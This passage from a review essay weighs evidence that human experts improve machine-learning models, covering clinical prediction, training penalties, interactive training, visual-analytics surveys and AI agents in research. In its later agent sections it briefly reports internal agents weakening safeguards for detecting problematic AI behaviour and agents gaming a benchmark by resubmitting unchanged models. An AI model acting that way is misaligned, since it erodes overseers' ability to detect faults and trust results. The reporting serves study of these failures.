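*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system in which an AI agent reads clinical notes and builds a simple model from yes-or-no questions about each patient. After each round, a team reviews the model and changes the agent's instructions, the data or the method. For a model that predicts which children with head injuries have a brain injury, the team was an emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They started with 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who didn't.

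| Round | Change before this round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.92 |
| 2 | Removed children with existing scan results or diagnoses, and asked only about the patient | 0.90 |
| 3 | Required each answer to affect risk in the medically expected direction | 0.90 |
| 4 | Gave the two hospital campuses equal weight | 0.91 |

The first model had the highest score but was the least useful. One of the questions it used was whether the notes mentioned a brain bleed. Doctors usually know this only after a scan, and the model was supposed to help decide who needs one. The team found that many children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Removing these children lowered the AUC but made the model better suited to its purpose. In the diabetes experiments, where success meant beating the starting accuracy, an edit like this would have counted as a failure.

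The third model also looked good until the team checked the campuses separately. Its AUC was 0.93 at one but only 0.71 at the other, which had supplied a quarter of the patients. Weighting the campuses equally raised the lower AUC to 0.80 without reducing the higher one. Since the team chose this remedy after seeing the scores, some of the improvement could be luck. In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, Feng and colleagues also tested the models on patients from a later period, which is a much better test than a score the team has been monitoring. They report that the process improved performance across both time periods and hospital sites.

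The final brain-injury model beat one built from a single list of plausible risk factors, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.88. This suggests that repeated revision helped, but it does not show whose input improved the model, because Feng and colleagues did not run the agent for four rounds without the doctor, or with only the data scientists. An experienced data scientist might have found the leaked diagnoses and the gap between campuses, though recognising that a brain bleed reveals the outcome being predicted takes some medical knowledge. *Who's Keeping Score?* does not show what experts contribute either, because all eight of its participants used the same tool on a single task, with no comparison group.

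### Learning from clinicians' corrections

Experts can also change training data without intending to. Many clinicians now use software that drafts a note from their conversation with a patient, and they correct the draft before signing it. They produce these corrections in large numbers during ordinary work, which makes the corrections attractive as training material. But Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial product and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input didn't support.

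Such additions aren't necessarily mistakes, since a doctor may have seen a new laboratory result or spoken to a colleague. But the model has no access to that information, so training it to reproduce the edited note may teach it to invent plausible results. Outside knowledge made doctors useful in the asthma case, but here it can make the model worse, because training treats a fact about one patient as something the model should have been able to infer.

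To test this, Jeong and colleagues used records from 5,821 hospital admissions. They had language models draft summaries of each stay, then used another model to simulate a clinician's edits, based on the summary a real clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 edits and judged all of them reasonable. Training on the edited summaries made new drafts more like the clinicians' summaries but also increased the amount of unsupported content. When the researchers first removed unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed faithful to the records. The edits were simulated, so the size of the effect may differ with real ones.

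## Interventions in the training of neural networks, by people and by AI agents

A nurse can remove insulin from the diabetes model by unticking a box, because insulin is a separate column in a table. A neural network that classifies photographs takes thousands of pixels as input, and a single pixel means nothing to a doctor or a biologist. People can instead mark the parts of an image that shouldn't matter, so that training discourages the network from relying on them, or change the training settings during training.

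### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built the first kind of steering into the loss, which is the number that a training algorithm makes as small as it can by adjusting the network's weights. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{weights}}$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, $L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}$, where $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ on the $n$th example, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The term is large when the correct class gets a low probability. The last term is the sum of the squared weights, a common form of regularization.

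The middle term contains the person's advice:

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person has marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative $g_{nd}$ measures how much the network's output would change if that input changed slightly. The loss includes a penalty for sensitivity to marked inputs only, and $\lambda_1$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to getting the answers right.

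Suppose a simple model predicts whether a leaf is diseased from its spots and the colour of the background. Its log odds of disease are 2 × spots + 3 × background, and it gives one leaf a 90% probability of disease. The derivative for each input is then its weight times $1 - 2 \times 0.9 = -0.8$. If a biologist has marked the background as irrelevant, the penalty is $\lambda_1 \times (3 \times -0.8)^2 = 5.76\lambda_1$. Reducing the background's weight to 0.5 would cut the penalty to $0.16\lambda_1$ if the prediction stayed at 90%. The model can still rely on the spots as much as before.

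Ross and colleagues tested the method on a standard collection of handwritten digits, adding a small grey square to a corner of every image as a misleading clue. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same kind of network reaches without any squares.

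Practitioners normally choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values on a development set. Ross and colleagues warn against this because a development set taken from the same data contains the same clue, so the network that exploits it scores best. They recommend choosing a value that makes the first two terms roughly equal in size. The value need not be exact, since one ten times too large or too small made little difference in their test.

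Marking images takes time. In an experiment with small coloured patterns, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to another. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

The researchers also propose a method for people who can't say in advance which inputs are irrelevant. The program trains a network, finds the inputs it relied on most, marks those as irrelevant and trains another. After a few rounds, an expert can compare and choose from several accurate networks that rely on different inputs. This worked on an artificial table that combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours. The first network relied on the flower measurements and did badly on test data without them, and later networks did better. But on the digits, the last networks in the series sometimes went back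 to the grey squares, so a person would still have to check.

### Leaves on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to a clue that nobody had deliberately added to the data. The team's plant scientists infected sugar beet with a fungus that causes leaf spots, cut discs from the leaves and placed them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed the discs with a camera that records many wavelengths, including some invisible to people. The dataset had 2,410 images, of which 504 showed healthy leaves.

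A neural network separated healthy from infected leaves with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes so that guessing would score 50%. The plant scientists found this suspicious because they knew the task was difficult. Heatmaps showed that the network recognised infected leaves largely by the agar around them. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but that clue would be useless in a field.

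The plant physiologists decided that the network should never base a prediction on the background. The researchers made a mask covering the background of every image, then retrained the network with the penalty. They applied the penalty to the network's last layer of image features, which correspond to regions of the image, instead of to single pixels. They had no images without the clue, so they made some by painting over the background.

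| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background painted in its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background painted in the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The experts' advice looks like a mistake on the original images, and it helped only once the clue was gone. Similarly, removing children with existing diagnoses lowered the brain-injury model's score but made the model more useful. In a smaller test, a network had learned to recognise photographs of horses by a text label in the corner, and correcting it also lowered test accuracy, from 78% to 73%.

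The painted images are an imperfect substitute for new ones because they look unlike anything in the training data, which may have caused errors in both networks. The corrected network also lost 8 to 13 percentage points on them, so it may still have been relying partly on the background. Photographs of other leaves on a different surface would have been a better test. The researchers chose $\lambda_1$ by looking at the heatmaps, so the improved heatmaps aren't independent evidence of success. The method also works only if the heatmaps accurately show what the network uses.

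The penalty failed on ordinary colour versions of the same images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the researchers could not make the network fully ignore the agar with any value of $\lambda_1$ they tried, from 0.1 to 1,000. An expert can steer a network towards better evidence only if the data contain that evidence, and the researchers explain that the signs of disease lie mainly in wavelengths that ordinary colour images leave out.

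It is also unclear how much expertise the correction required. The researchers simulated the interaction by applying one rule to all the images, and someone who knew nothing about plants could have guessed that a leaf disease should be visible on the leaf. Cropping out the background before training might have been simpler. Schramowski and colleagues argue that their method is more useful when experts recognise a wrong reason but don't know the right one. Half the infected samples had no visible spots, so even a plant physiologist could not have marked where to look. Knowledge of the disease was probably more useful afterwards, for recognising that the corrected network relied on spots typical of the fungus.

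### Advice compared with more labels

Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020) object in *LIMEADE* that researchers had mostly tested such methods on data with artificial biases that one simple piece of advice could correct. They ask whether advice improves realistic models more than the same effort spent on labelling. Their method doesn't need access to a network's internals. If a network mistakes a skier for a skateboarder, a person can mark the skis as evidence against skateboarding. The program then finds 50 unlabelled images with similar regions, labels them "not skateboarding" and retrains the network.

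Simulated advice improved twenty image classifiers that had very few labelled examples, but the benefit seemed to shrink as the number of labels grew. In a system that recommends scientific papers, advice about words such as "agents" improved the recommendations, but not significantly more than a comparable number of extra labels did. These results resemble those for highlighted words, where people's advice also helped most when data were scarce.

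*From Attribution to Action*, the 2026 study in which experts corrected an image model, does not settle the question either, because it did not measure overall improvement.

### Changing the settings during a run

The other way to steer a neural network is to intervene in the training run itself. People most often change the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of each correction to the weights. Suppose a network had a single weight $w$ and its loss were $w^2$, which is smallest at zero. Each training step subtracts the learning rate times the slope, $2w$, from $w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.8, so it approaches zero. With a rate of 1.1, each step multiplies it by −1.2, so it changes sign and moves further from zero each time.

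Practitioners usually set the learning-rate schedule in advance, and stop and restart the run if something goes wrong. When Meta trained its language model OPT, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss diverged, the team chose by hand which checkpoint to return to. *Interactive Training* presents software that lets people intervene in a run without stopping it.

The user works at a dashboard with live charts of the loss and the size of the gradients, next to controls for the learning rate, the model, the data and the saved versions, called checkpoints. A control server passes each command to the training program, which applies it after the next step. The server also sends new measurements back to the dashboard and records every command so that others can replay the run. A user who thinks the run went wrong an hour ago can load an earlier checkpoint and continue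 from there with different settings. The software keeps a separate history for each branch, and the user can compare them. Branching is convenient but, like rollback in the diabetes tool, it can encourage overfitting to the development set.

In the first of the paper's three demonstrations, an expert adjusted the learning rate while GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on Wikipedia text. The expert lowered the rate when the loss began to oscillate. The model ended with a lower loss on the development set than one trained on a fixed schedule, in which the learning rate fell steadily from 0.00001 to zero.

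A single expert's run can't show that experts generally do better than fixed schedules, because another expert, or the same one on a second attempt, might have done worse. The comparison also used only one schedule. If a higher starting rate would have worked just as well, a program could have found it by trying ten schedules. A fair test would need several experts, repeated runs, a baseline with the same computing time to search for a good schedule, and a final measurement on data not used in training or tuning.

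The second demonstration replaced the expert with o4-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers deliberately started GPT-2's training at a learning rate of 0.005, which was far too high and 500 times the first demonstration's starting rate of 0.00001. At every step, o4-mini received the history of losses and learning rates and chose whether to double the rate, halve it or leave it alone. Nine halvings would bring the rate down to about the first demonstration's starting rate. o4-mini lowered the rate, and training recovered.

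The demonstration's only comparison was with a run that kept the learning rate at 0.005 throughout, which almost any reduction would have beaten. Standard training software already includes simple rules that cut the learning rate when the loss stops improving. The demonstration shows that a general-purpose language model can also do this, but not that it does so better than these rules.

In the third demonstration, people supplied data instead of settings. NeuralOS is a model that imitates a computer desktop by predicting the next screen image from the user's mouse and keyboard actions. Its developers first trained it for two months on artificial recordings, then put it online and collected 746 recordings of real use over 14 days. They added these to the training data while the model was still training. Before this, the model usually failed to show the Firefox browser opening, which takes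 more than 40 screen images after the click. Afterwards it usually succeeded, and it also learned to show new folders. The evidence is example images, without scores, and the paper doesn't compare the result with stopping the run, adding the recordings and starting again. The improvement probably came from the realistic data rather than from adding it during training.

### AI agents as watchers of training runs

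AI agents have become much more capable since o4-mini, and AI companies now use them for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October 2026, agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

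Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may be due to its researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents. The figures also don't show whether models turned out better when an agent watched the run than when a person did. But they make it hard to argue that training generally needs a person to watch the dashboard for a rising loss.

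OpenAI's researchers were less satisfied with the agents' judgement about research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), those interviewed said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents can also steer in unwanted directions. EconoTimes mentions an incident report in which OpenAI described two internal agents that had weakened safeguards for detecting problematic AI behaviour.

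### Agents that search for training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents the larger task of inventing methods to correct faults in a model's behaviour. The study covered ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user who is wrong. The models to be corrected were small, with roughly two to seven billion weights.

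For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

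If a method raised a model's honesty from 60% of cases to 80%, it closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined the results from three to five benchmarks using their geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

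The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Most of the experiments with human experts provide weaker evidence of improvement on new data.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' result, and they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result does show that many attempts with feedback can beat one attempt without it. An agent cost about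 $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing human steering. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents given a researcher's idea had to try it faithfully first but could abandon it later. The two groups performed about equally well. Both had read the same research literature, written largely by people, so the experiment tested only whether an additional suggestion from an expert helped.

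People still chose the faults, the benchmarks and the rules. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The health workers at the diabetes dashboard may unknowingly have benefited from the same kind of luck.

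### Judging research without a score

The agents in that study could find out within about an hour whether an idea had worked, but much research offers no such feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to supervise, agents may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then be confident in a model that is still unsafe.

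Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such research. In their study, an agent with poor judgement could discard its bad ideas after seeing the scores. Without scores, somebody has to judge the work itself, and OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' judgement. Human judgement is therefore likely to matter most where there is no trustworthy score or the score measures the wrong thing, although people can miss the errors too.

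### ML expertise and domain knowledge

All these comparisons between people and agents concern the expertise of ML practitioners and AI researchers, such as how to choose a learning rate or invent a training method. None of the studies tested whether an agent can replace a nurse who knows how a ward measures blood pressure, or a plant physiologist who knows what a leaf disease looks like.

Agents have a lot of general knowledge about such subjects. If a current agent examined the heatmaps, it would probably recognise that a model of leaf disease shouldn't depend on agar. But an agent told only to maximise accuracy would have had little reason to examine them, because the flawed network already scored 99%. Once someone had raised the suspicion, the agent could have written the masks, added the penalty and retrained the network by itself.

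If an agent can manage the training, as Sutton's argument about general methods suggests, a biologist has little use for a dashboard of learning rates and gradients. A tool for domain experts instead needs to let them learn what the model depends on and object in ordinary language, as the doctor on the HACHI team could. A useful experiment would give the same agent the leaf images with and without a plant physiologist's advice, then test the resulting networks on leaves photographed somewhere else.

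## What case studies and surveys of visual tools show

Most of the published support for expert steering comes from papers that present a visual tool and describe a few people using it, and only a small part comes from controlled experiments. Tam, Kothari and Chen (2017) go further than most in *An Analysis of Machine- and Human-Analytics in Classification*. They compare decision trees that people built with a visual tool to trees that algorithms built from the same data, and try to explain why the people's trees did better.

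Both of their cases use parallel coordinates, the same kind of chart that Estivill-Castro and colleagues used. Each example is a line crossing a set of vertical axes, coloured by its class. The person looks for an axis on which one colour bunches and drags a bar over that stretch, and the tool immediately highlights the lines that pass through it. If the selection separates the classes well, it becomes a branch of the tree, and the person continues with the remaining examples.

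### Sorting faces

In the first case, the task was to sort short videos of faces into anger, surprise, sadness and smiles. The case first appeared in a paper by Tam, Fang and colleagues (2011), *Visualization of Time-Series Data in Parameter Space for Understanding Facial Dynamics*. The team had 68 videos of 22 people. Software tracked 14 measurements in each video, such as mouth width and eye size, and summarised each measurement in 23 numbers, giving 322 features per video. A researcher who specialised in computer graphics built a decision tree by hand, and the team compared it with one built by C4.5, a standard algorithm.

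The hand-built tree classified all 68 videos correctly, and C4.5's tree classified 67 correctly. But these were the videos used to build the trees, and the team had no test set. Tam, Fang and colleagues say they treat the comparison with caution because the dataset is so small. The 2017 paper doesn't repeat this warning and calls the hand-built tree better.

With 322 features to choose from, it isn't hard to fit 68 videos perfectly. The published diagrams show that the hand-built tree uses 13 thresholds and C4.5's only five, so the hand-built tree could more easily fit chance patterns in the data. Its perfect score includes a video that the database labelled as anger but the researchers thought looked sad. They kept the label, so anger counted as the correct answer.

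### Sorting pictures of charts

The second case is better evidence because it has test sets. The researchers collected 196 images from the internet, 49 each of bubble charts, treemaps, bar graphs and parallel coordinates. Software extracted 222 features from each image, including its shape, background colour and the positions of any circles. One researcher built three trees by hand, and the team compared them with trees from C4.5 and CART, another standard algorithm. The image counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

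| Training images | Test images | C4.5 | CART | Person with charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 60 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| 60 | 136 | 62.5% | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| About 116, with few bubble charts | 60 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 71.7% |

In the first test, the person's tree classified 42 images correctly, one more than the algorithms. In the second it beat CART by four images, and in the third it beat C4.5 by six. An accuracy of 70% on 60 images has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so only the third test suggests much of an advantage. Even that result comes from one person and one random division of the images. The person also scored higher in the third test than in the first, despite having fewer images to learn from, which shows how much these figures depend on luck.

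Still, the third result is plausible. People know what a bubble chart looks like without dozens of examples, and the rest of the evidence also suggests that human knowledge helps most when data are scarce.

But the person may have had another advantage, because a researcher who builds three trees in a row may remember some of the images, while an algorithm starts each run from scratch. The team describes randomly dividing the same 196 images again for each test. If the divisions were independent, an image in the third test set had about a 70% chance of having been a training image in the first test.

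The researcher also had help from C4.5. The tool could sort the 222 axes by C4.5's ranking, and the researcher typically inspected between 5 and 20 of them before choosing. C4.5 also proposed a threshold, which the researcher almost always moved. The comparison is therefore between C4.5 alone and C4.5 with a person correcting it. This is a reasonable test of visual analytics, which is supposed to combine the two, but it doesn't show that a person could have managed without the algorithm. The paper doesn't report how long the trees took to build, and it compares them only with single trees. A random forest usually predicts better than a single tree and needs no extra human work.

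### What the person knew

Tam, Kothari and Chen list several things that the people took into account and the algorithms did not. Some came from knowledge of the subject. A smile widens the mouth and curves the lips but leaves the eyebrows fairly still, so the person looked for those features. Bubble charts have circles clustered around the middle of the image, so the person often chose a feature that measures this. People could also go back to the original material, such as the video, which C4.5 could not do. When one odd smile spoiled an otherwise useful axis, the person avoided that axis.

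The rest of the people's advantage came from technique. They put thresholds midway between two groups instead of right next to one of them. They preferred a split that did well on two statistics over a split that was best on only one. They also checked whether a choice would make the next split easier. Programmers can build all of these techniques into an algorithm, so a better algorithm might have removed part of the advantage.

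The subject knowledge wasn't very specialised either. Almost everyone knows what a smile looks like, and neither of the people who built the trees was a psychologist. So the two cases are better evidence for involving people in general than for involving domain experts.

### Counting knowledge in bits

To explain the results, Tam, Kothari and Chen estimate how much information the person and the algorithm each had. They assume 7.4 billion people, each with five recognisable versions of each of the four expressions. This makes 148 billion possible expressions, and picking out one of them takes $\log_2(148 \times 10^9) \approx 37.1$ bits. They then multiply the 37.1 bits by the share of all these expressions that somebody knows:

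| What is known | Expressions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The 68 videos | 68 | 0.000000017 |
| The videos and 200 acquaintances | 4,068 | 0.0000010 |
| One imagined version of each expression for everyone alive | 29.6 billion | 7.4 |

They credit the algorithm with half of the first figure because it loses detail when it splits each measurement into two groups. They credit the person with the last figure because people can look at a stranger's photograph and imagine the stranger smiling. By this count, the person has 871 million times as much information as the algorithm.

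Almost all of that ratio depends on the assumption about imagination. If we count only the videos and the 200 acquaintances, the person has about 120 times as much. The share of possible examples that someone has seen is also not a standard measure of information. In information theory, the usual measure is how much the knowledge reduces uncertainty about the answer, and with four possible expressions, that uncertainty is never more than 2 bits per video.

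The count also ignores whether the knowledge is right. For example, placing two thresholds on an axis with 100 possible positions counts as $2\log_2 100 \approx 13.3$ bits of known information, even if the person places them at random. Chen and Golan's cost-benefit measure, by contrast, at least subtracts something for false beliefs. Tam, Kothari and Chen do point out that having knowledge available isn't the same as using it, and that using it has a cost. Their estimate is best read as a reminder that people bring a lot of background knowledge to a small dataset, but the test scores are much better evidence of how much that knowledge helped.

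### Two surveys with different conclusions

Two cases can't show how visual tools usually perform, but two surveys cover many more. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviews 52 papers published between 2010 and 2022. It includes only papers that explain how a person could use a visual tool to change some part of the machine-learning process, so one would expect many such changes among them.

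| What the paper describes | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study, with real or imaginary users | 52 |
| An action that someone took or could take | 42 |
| An action that someone actually took | 27 |
| An action that an expert took | 15 |
| The effect of an action on the model or its training | 19 |

In 12 of the 27 papers with a real action, only the papers' own authors acted, in demonstrations they had designed. Some of the 19 reported effects may come from such demonstrations. At most 15 papers, and probably fewer, therefore report what an *expert's* action did to a model.

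Most of the experts were not domain experts. When working out what a tool should do, researchers involved ML practitioners in 26 papers, domain experts in five, and both in five. Even if the last two groups don't overlap, domain experts helped shape fewer than a fifth of the tools. In several papers, the same few experts advised on the design and then evaluated the result. They may have liked the tool partly because it reflected their own requests.

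The other survey is more recent and much more positive. Xing and colleagues classified 184 papers from 2016 to 2025. In 60.3% of them, users took concrete actions within the tool, and in another 12.5% they acted outside it, for instance by writing code. A further 12.0% only suggested possible actions, and 15.2% reported none. In their abstract, Xing and colleagues call this "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning.

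The surveys differ more in their conclusions than in their counts. About 52% of the papers in the older survey describe an action that someone took, compared with about 73% in the newer one. Some of this difference may be because the newer survey includes recent tools in which users rewrite a language model's instructions, and such tools almost always involve some action.

The main disagreement is about whether a user's action is evidence that the model improved. Xing and colleagues recorded 24 categories of information for each paper, including the type of model, the charts and the kind of action, but not whether the model improved. A paper in which a user changed a learning rate counts as reporting an action whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. In the film-review experiment described earlier, participants deleted an average of 28 words each. Under this coding, those deletions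 would be a clear example of people putting their knowledge into a model, yet the average model did not improve on new reviews.

Xing and colleagues also rely on a theoretical argument. A summary statistic such as average accuracy discards nearly all the detail in the data, while a chart keeps more of it and takes about as long to read. They conclude that using both should give people more benefit for their effort. That may be true, but the survey doesn't measure effort or benefit. Tam, Kothari and Chen's paper isn't independent support, because Min Chen co-wrote both papers and helped develop the theory behind them.

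The survey's appendix is more cautious than its abstract. One of its guidelines is to always show the model's prediction to people labelling data, but its list of open questions includes whether seeing predictions might bias them. Another open question is how to find out whether tools that only explain a model lead to better models.

### Why successful cases are easy to find

Even a paper that reports a real improvement may give a misleading picture of the tool. Suppose a tool helps in one session out of five, does equal harm in another one out of five, and otherwise makes no difference. Its average effect is zero, but a team that tries it ten times has a $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$ chance of at least one success, which the team can then present as its case study.

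Choosing a good example need not be dishonest, because a paper about a new tool has to show what the tool is for, and a session that found nothing would illustrate that poorly. But readers need to know how hard the example was to find, and Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally didn't report this. One exception was a paper on LSTMVis, a tool for examining neural networks that process text. It reported that its authors had explored many possible uses before selecting a few.

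Success is even easier on familiar datasets. Nine of the 52 papers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and six used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Researchers have studied both for years. Designers who already know which digits a network confuses can adjust a tool's charts until the confusion is easy to see. The tool may then be much less useful on data with unknown problems.

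The way surveys select papers adds to the problem. Xing and colleagues drew all their papers from one visualization conference and excluded empirical studies that did not involve a concrete tool. A team that found it could solve its problem without a visual tool would have had little to submit there. The survey is a good guide to what tool designers do, but its sample would look similar even if most of the tools made no difference to the final models.

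Comparisons with people working without the tool would help, but they are rare. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 30 papers on such systems at the same conference in 2021. The systems served many purposes besides building models. In 22 papers, researchers observed people using the system, with an average of 4.7 participants, and 12 papers described imaginary users. Only three papers compared the system with an alternative in a controlled experiment, and only one of those measured how well people performed the task.

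According to Subramonyam and Hullman, one of the papers on CNNVis, a tool for inspecting image classifiers, describes an expert who used the tool, added batch normalization to a network and retrained it, which reduced the error by 9%. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network as it trains, is a common way to improve training, so an expert might well have tried it without CNNVis. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tool's charts.

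Steering may have benefits besides accuracy. Subramonyam and Hullman also mention work on BaobabView, the tool for editing decision trees, where users' edits made the model much smaller but left its accuracy about the same. A smaller model can be easier to check. Comparing its size before and after the edits is reasonably convincing evidence, because luck doesn't affect the number of nodes the way it affects a test score.

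### The defence of exploratory studies

Many visualization researchers would reply that these criticisms apply the wrong standard. Their usual method is the design study, in which researchers work with people who have a practical problem, build a tool for it and report what they learned. The aim is to explore what might work. A large experiment on an early prototype could waste experts' time and measure faults that the designers would soon have fixed. Finding those faults by watching five people use the tool takes less effort.

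Wu, Deng and colleagues interviewed researchers who had built such systems and found several practical obstacles to controlled experiments. Many fields have no obvious alternative to compare with and no standard tasks. Competing tools are often unavailable because their developers never released the code. The researchers disagreed about whether reviewers should demand comparisons. One warned that positive comments from experts "might be cherry-picked", and another said that many systems are never used in practice because they are too complicated.

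The defence is convincing for papers that present a tool as a promising idea, but not for those that also claim that human knowledge improves models. Subramonyam and Hullman accept that exploratory work is legitimate and that it may be too early to expect its results to generalise. They object when papers draw general conclusions from it, or when later papers cite a series of case studies as proof that the whole approach has had "great success".

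*VILOD* (2025), which presents a visual tool for labelling objects in images, continues this habit. According to the paper, one key benefit of visual analytics is that it gives insight faster than purely computational or manual methods can. None of the evidence described so far justifies such a general claim.

### A study that could settle the question

Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that papers on visual tools report seven things:

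1. every dataset used in the examples and the evaluation
2. limits on the amount of data and memory the tool can handle
3. how long people need to learn the tool
4. where users became confused or failed
5. the performance of the model, and of the larger system around it, before and after the changes
6. the settings used to prepare the data and how the researchers chose them
7. how much time and effort the researchers spent finding their examples

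The fifth recommendation would separate actions from improvements, and the last would show how selective the success stories are. But a paper could follow all seven and still not answer the main question, because none requires a comparison group or a test on held-out data.

A decisive study would measure the effects of the visual tool and the expert separately. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with a data scientist using either the visual tool or only ordinary tables and scores. The difference between the two groups' results would show what the charts contribute. A third group of data scientists would use the tool without a doctor, to show what medical knowledge contributes. An AI agent with the same records and computing budget would show whether people are needed for the task.

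Everyone would start from the same model and have the same amount of time, including time to learn the tool. The records should be ones the tool's designers have never studied. The software would save every version of the model so the researchers could see how many changes each team tried. This would be new for most tools, since Xing and colleagues found only about 15 papers in which users could save or manage earlier runs.

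Each team would choose one final model, and the researchers would test it once, on later patients and on patients from another hospital. This test could miss some mistakes. For example, if both hospitals send asthma patients straight to intensive care, a model that treats asthma as protective will still score well. Independent doctors should therefore judge the changes too, without knowing which group made which model.

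The researchers should also test what participants understand about the model. *Model Literacy* (2026) argues that evaluations of visual tools have mostly neglected this, and that evaluators may blame a chart for mistakes participants make because they misunderstand the calculation behind it. In the hospital study, such a test would help explain why some doctors benefited from the tool and others did not.

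Such a study would be large. In the film-review experiment, the change in test score had a standard deviation of 0.019 between participants. Suppose the results of the hospital study varied by the same amount, and the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would need about

$$2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.019}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 57$$

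participants or teams. With five per group, which is typical of observational studies, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.034 or more. It would be cheaper for each team to work on several datasets, some with the tool and some without, because the researchers could then compare each team with itself. They could also test a single chart by removing it from the tool, as one of the people interviewed by Wu, Deng and colleagues suggested.

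### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Small panels of experts remain common in recent work. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool for examining explanations of models that use weather data. Three experts evaluated it, two in visualization and one in meteorological data. The paper calls the evaluation formative and names long-term case studies as the next step. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) describes a study with two experts who had not helped to build the tool. They explored a dataset about penguins, then answered questions about a model trained on a dataset about glass, and finally filled in usability questionnaires.

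Other recent evaluations do include a comparison. For *VAR* (2025), a tool for choosing among models that perform about equally well, five senior experts were asked to compare it with the numerical methods they were used to. Experts can judge whether a tool suits their work, but their opinions don't show whether they would choose a better model with it. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared different systems in a study with eight graduate students. It reports that participants needed time to learn, especially in the first tasks, and warns that the models will appear to agree too often or too seldom if users choose the wrong rule for when two detections count as the same object. The third and fourth recommendations call for this kind of information.

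Two studies described earlier come closer to measuring the effect of steering, but both have important gaps. The 2025 diabetes experiment randomly assigned health workers to groups, but every group had the tool, and there was no final score on held-out patients. The HACHI team tested its kidney models on later patients but had no comparison team working without a doctor.

Researchers could combine the two designs using existing methods. They could randomly assign teams to work with or without a doctor, let each team revise a model for several rounds, and test the final versions on later patients. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough doctors.

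## Whether visual explanations match the model

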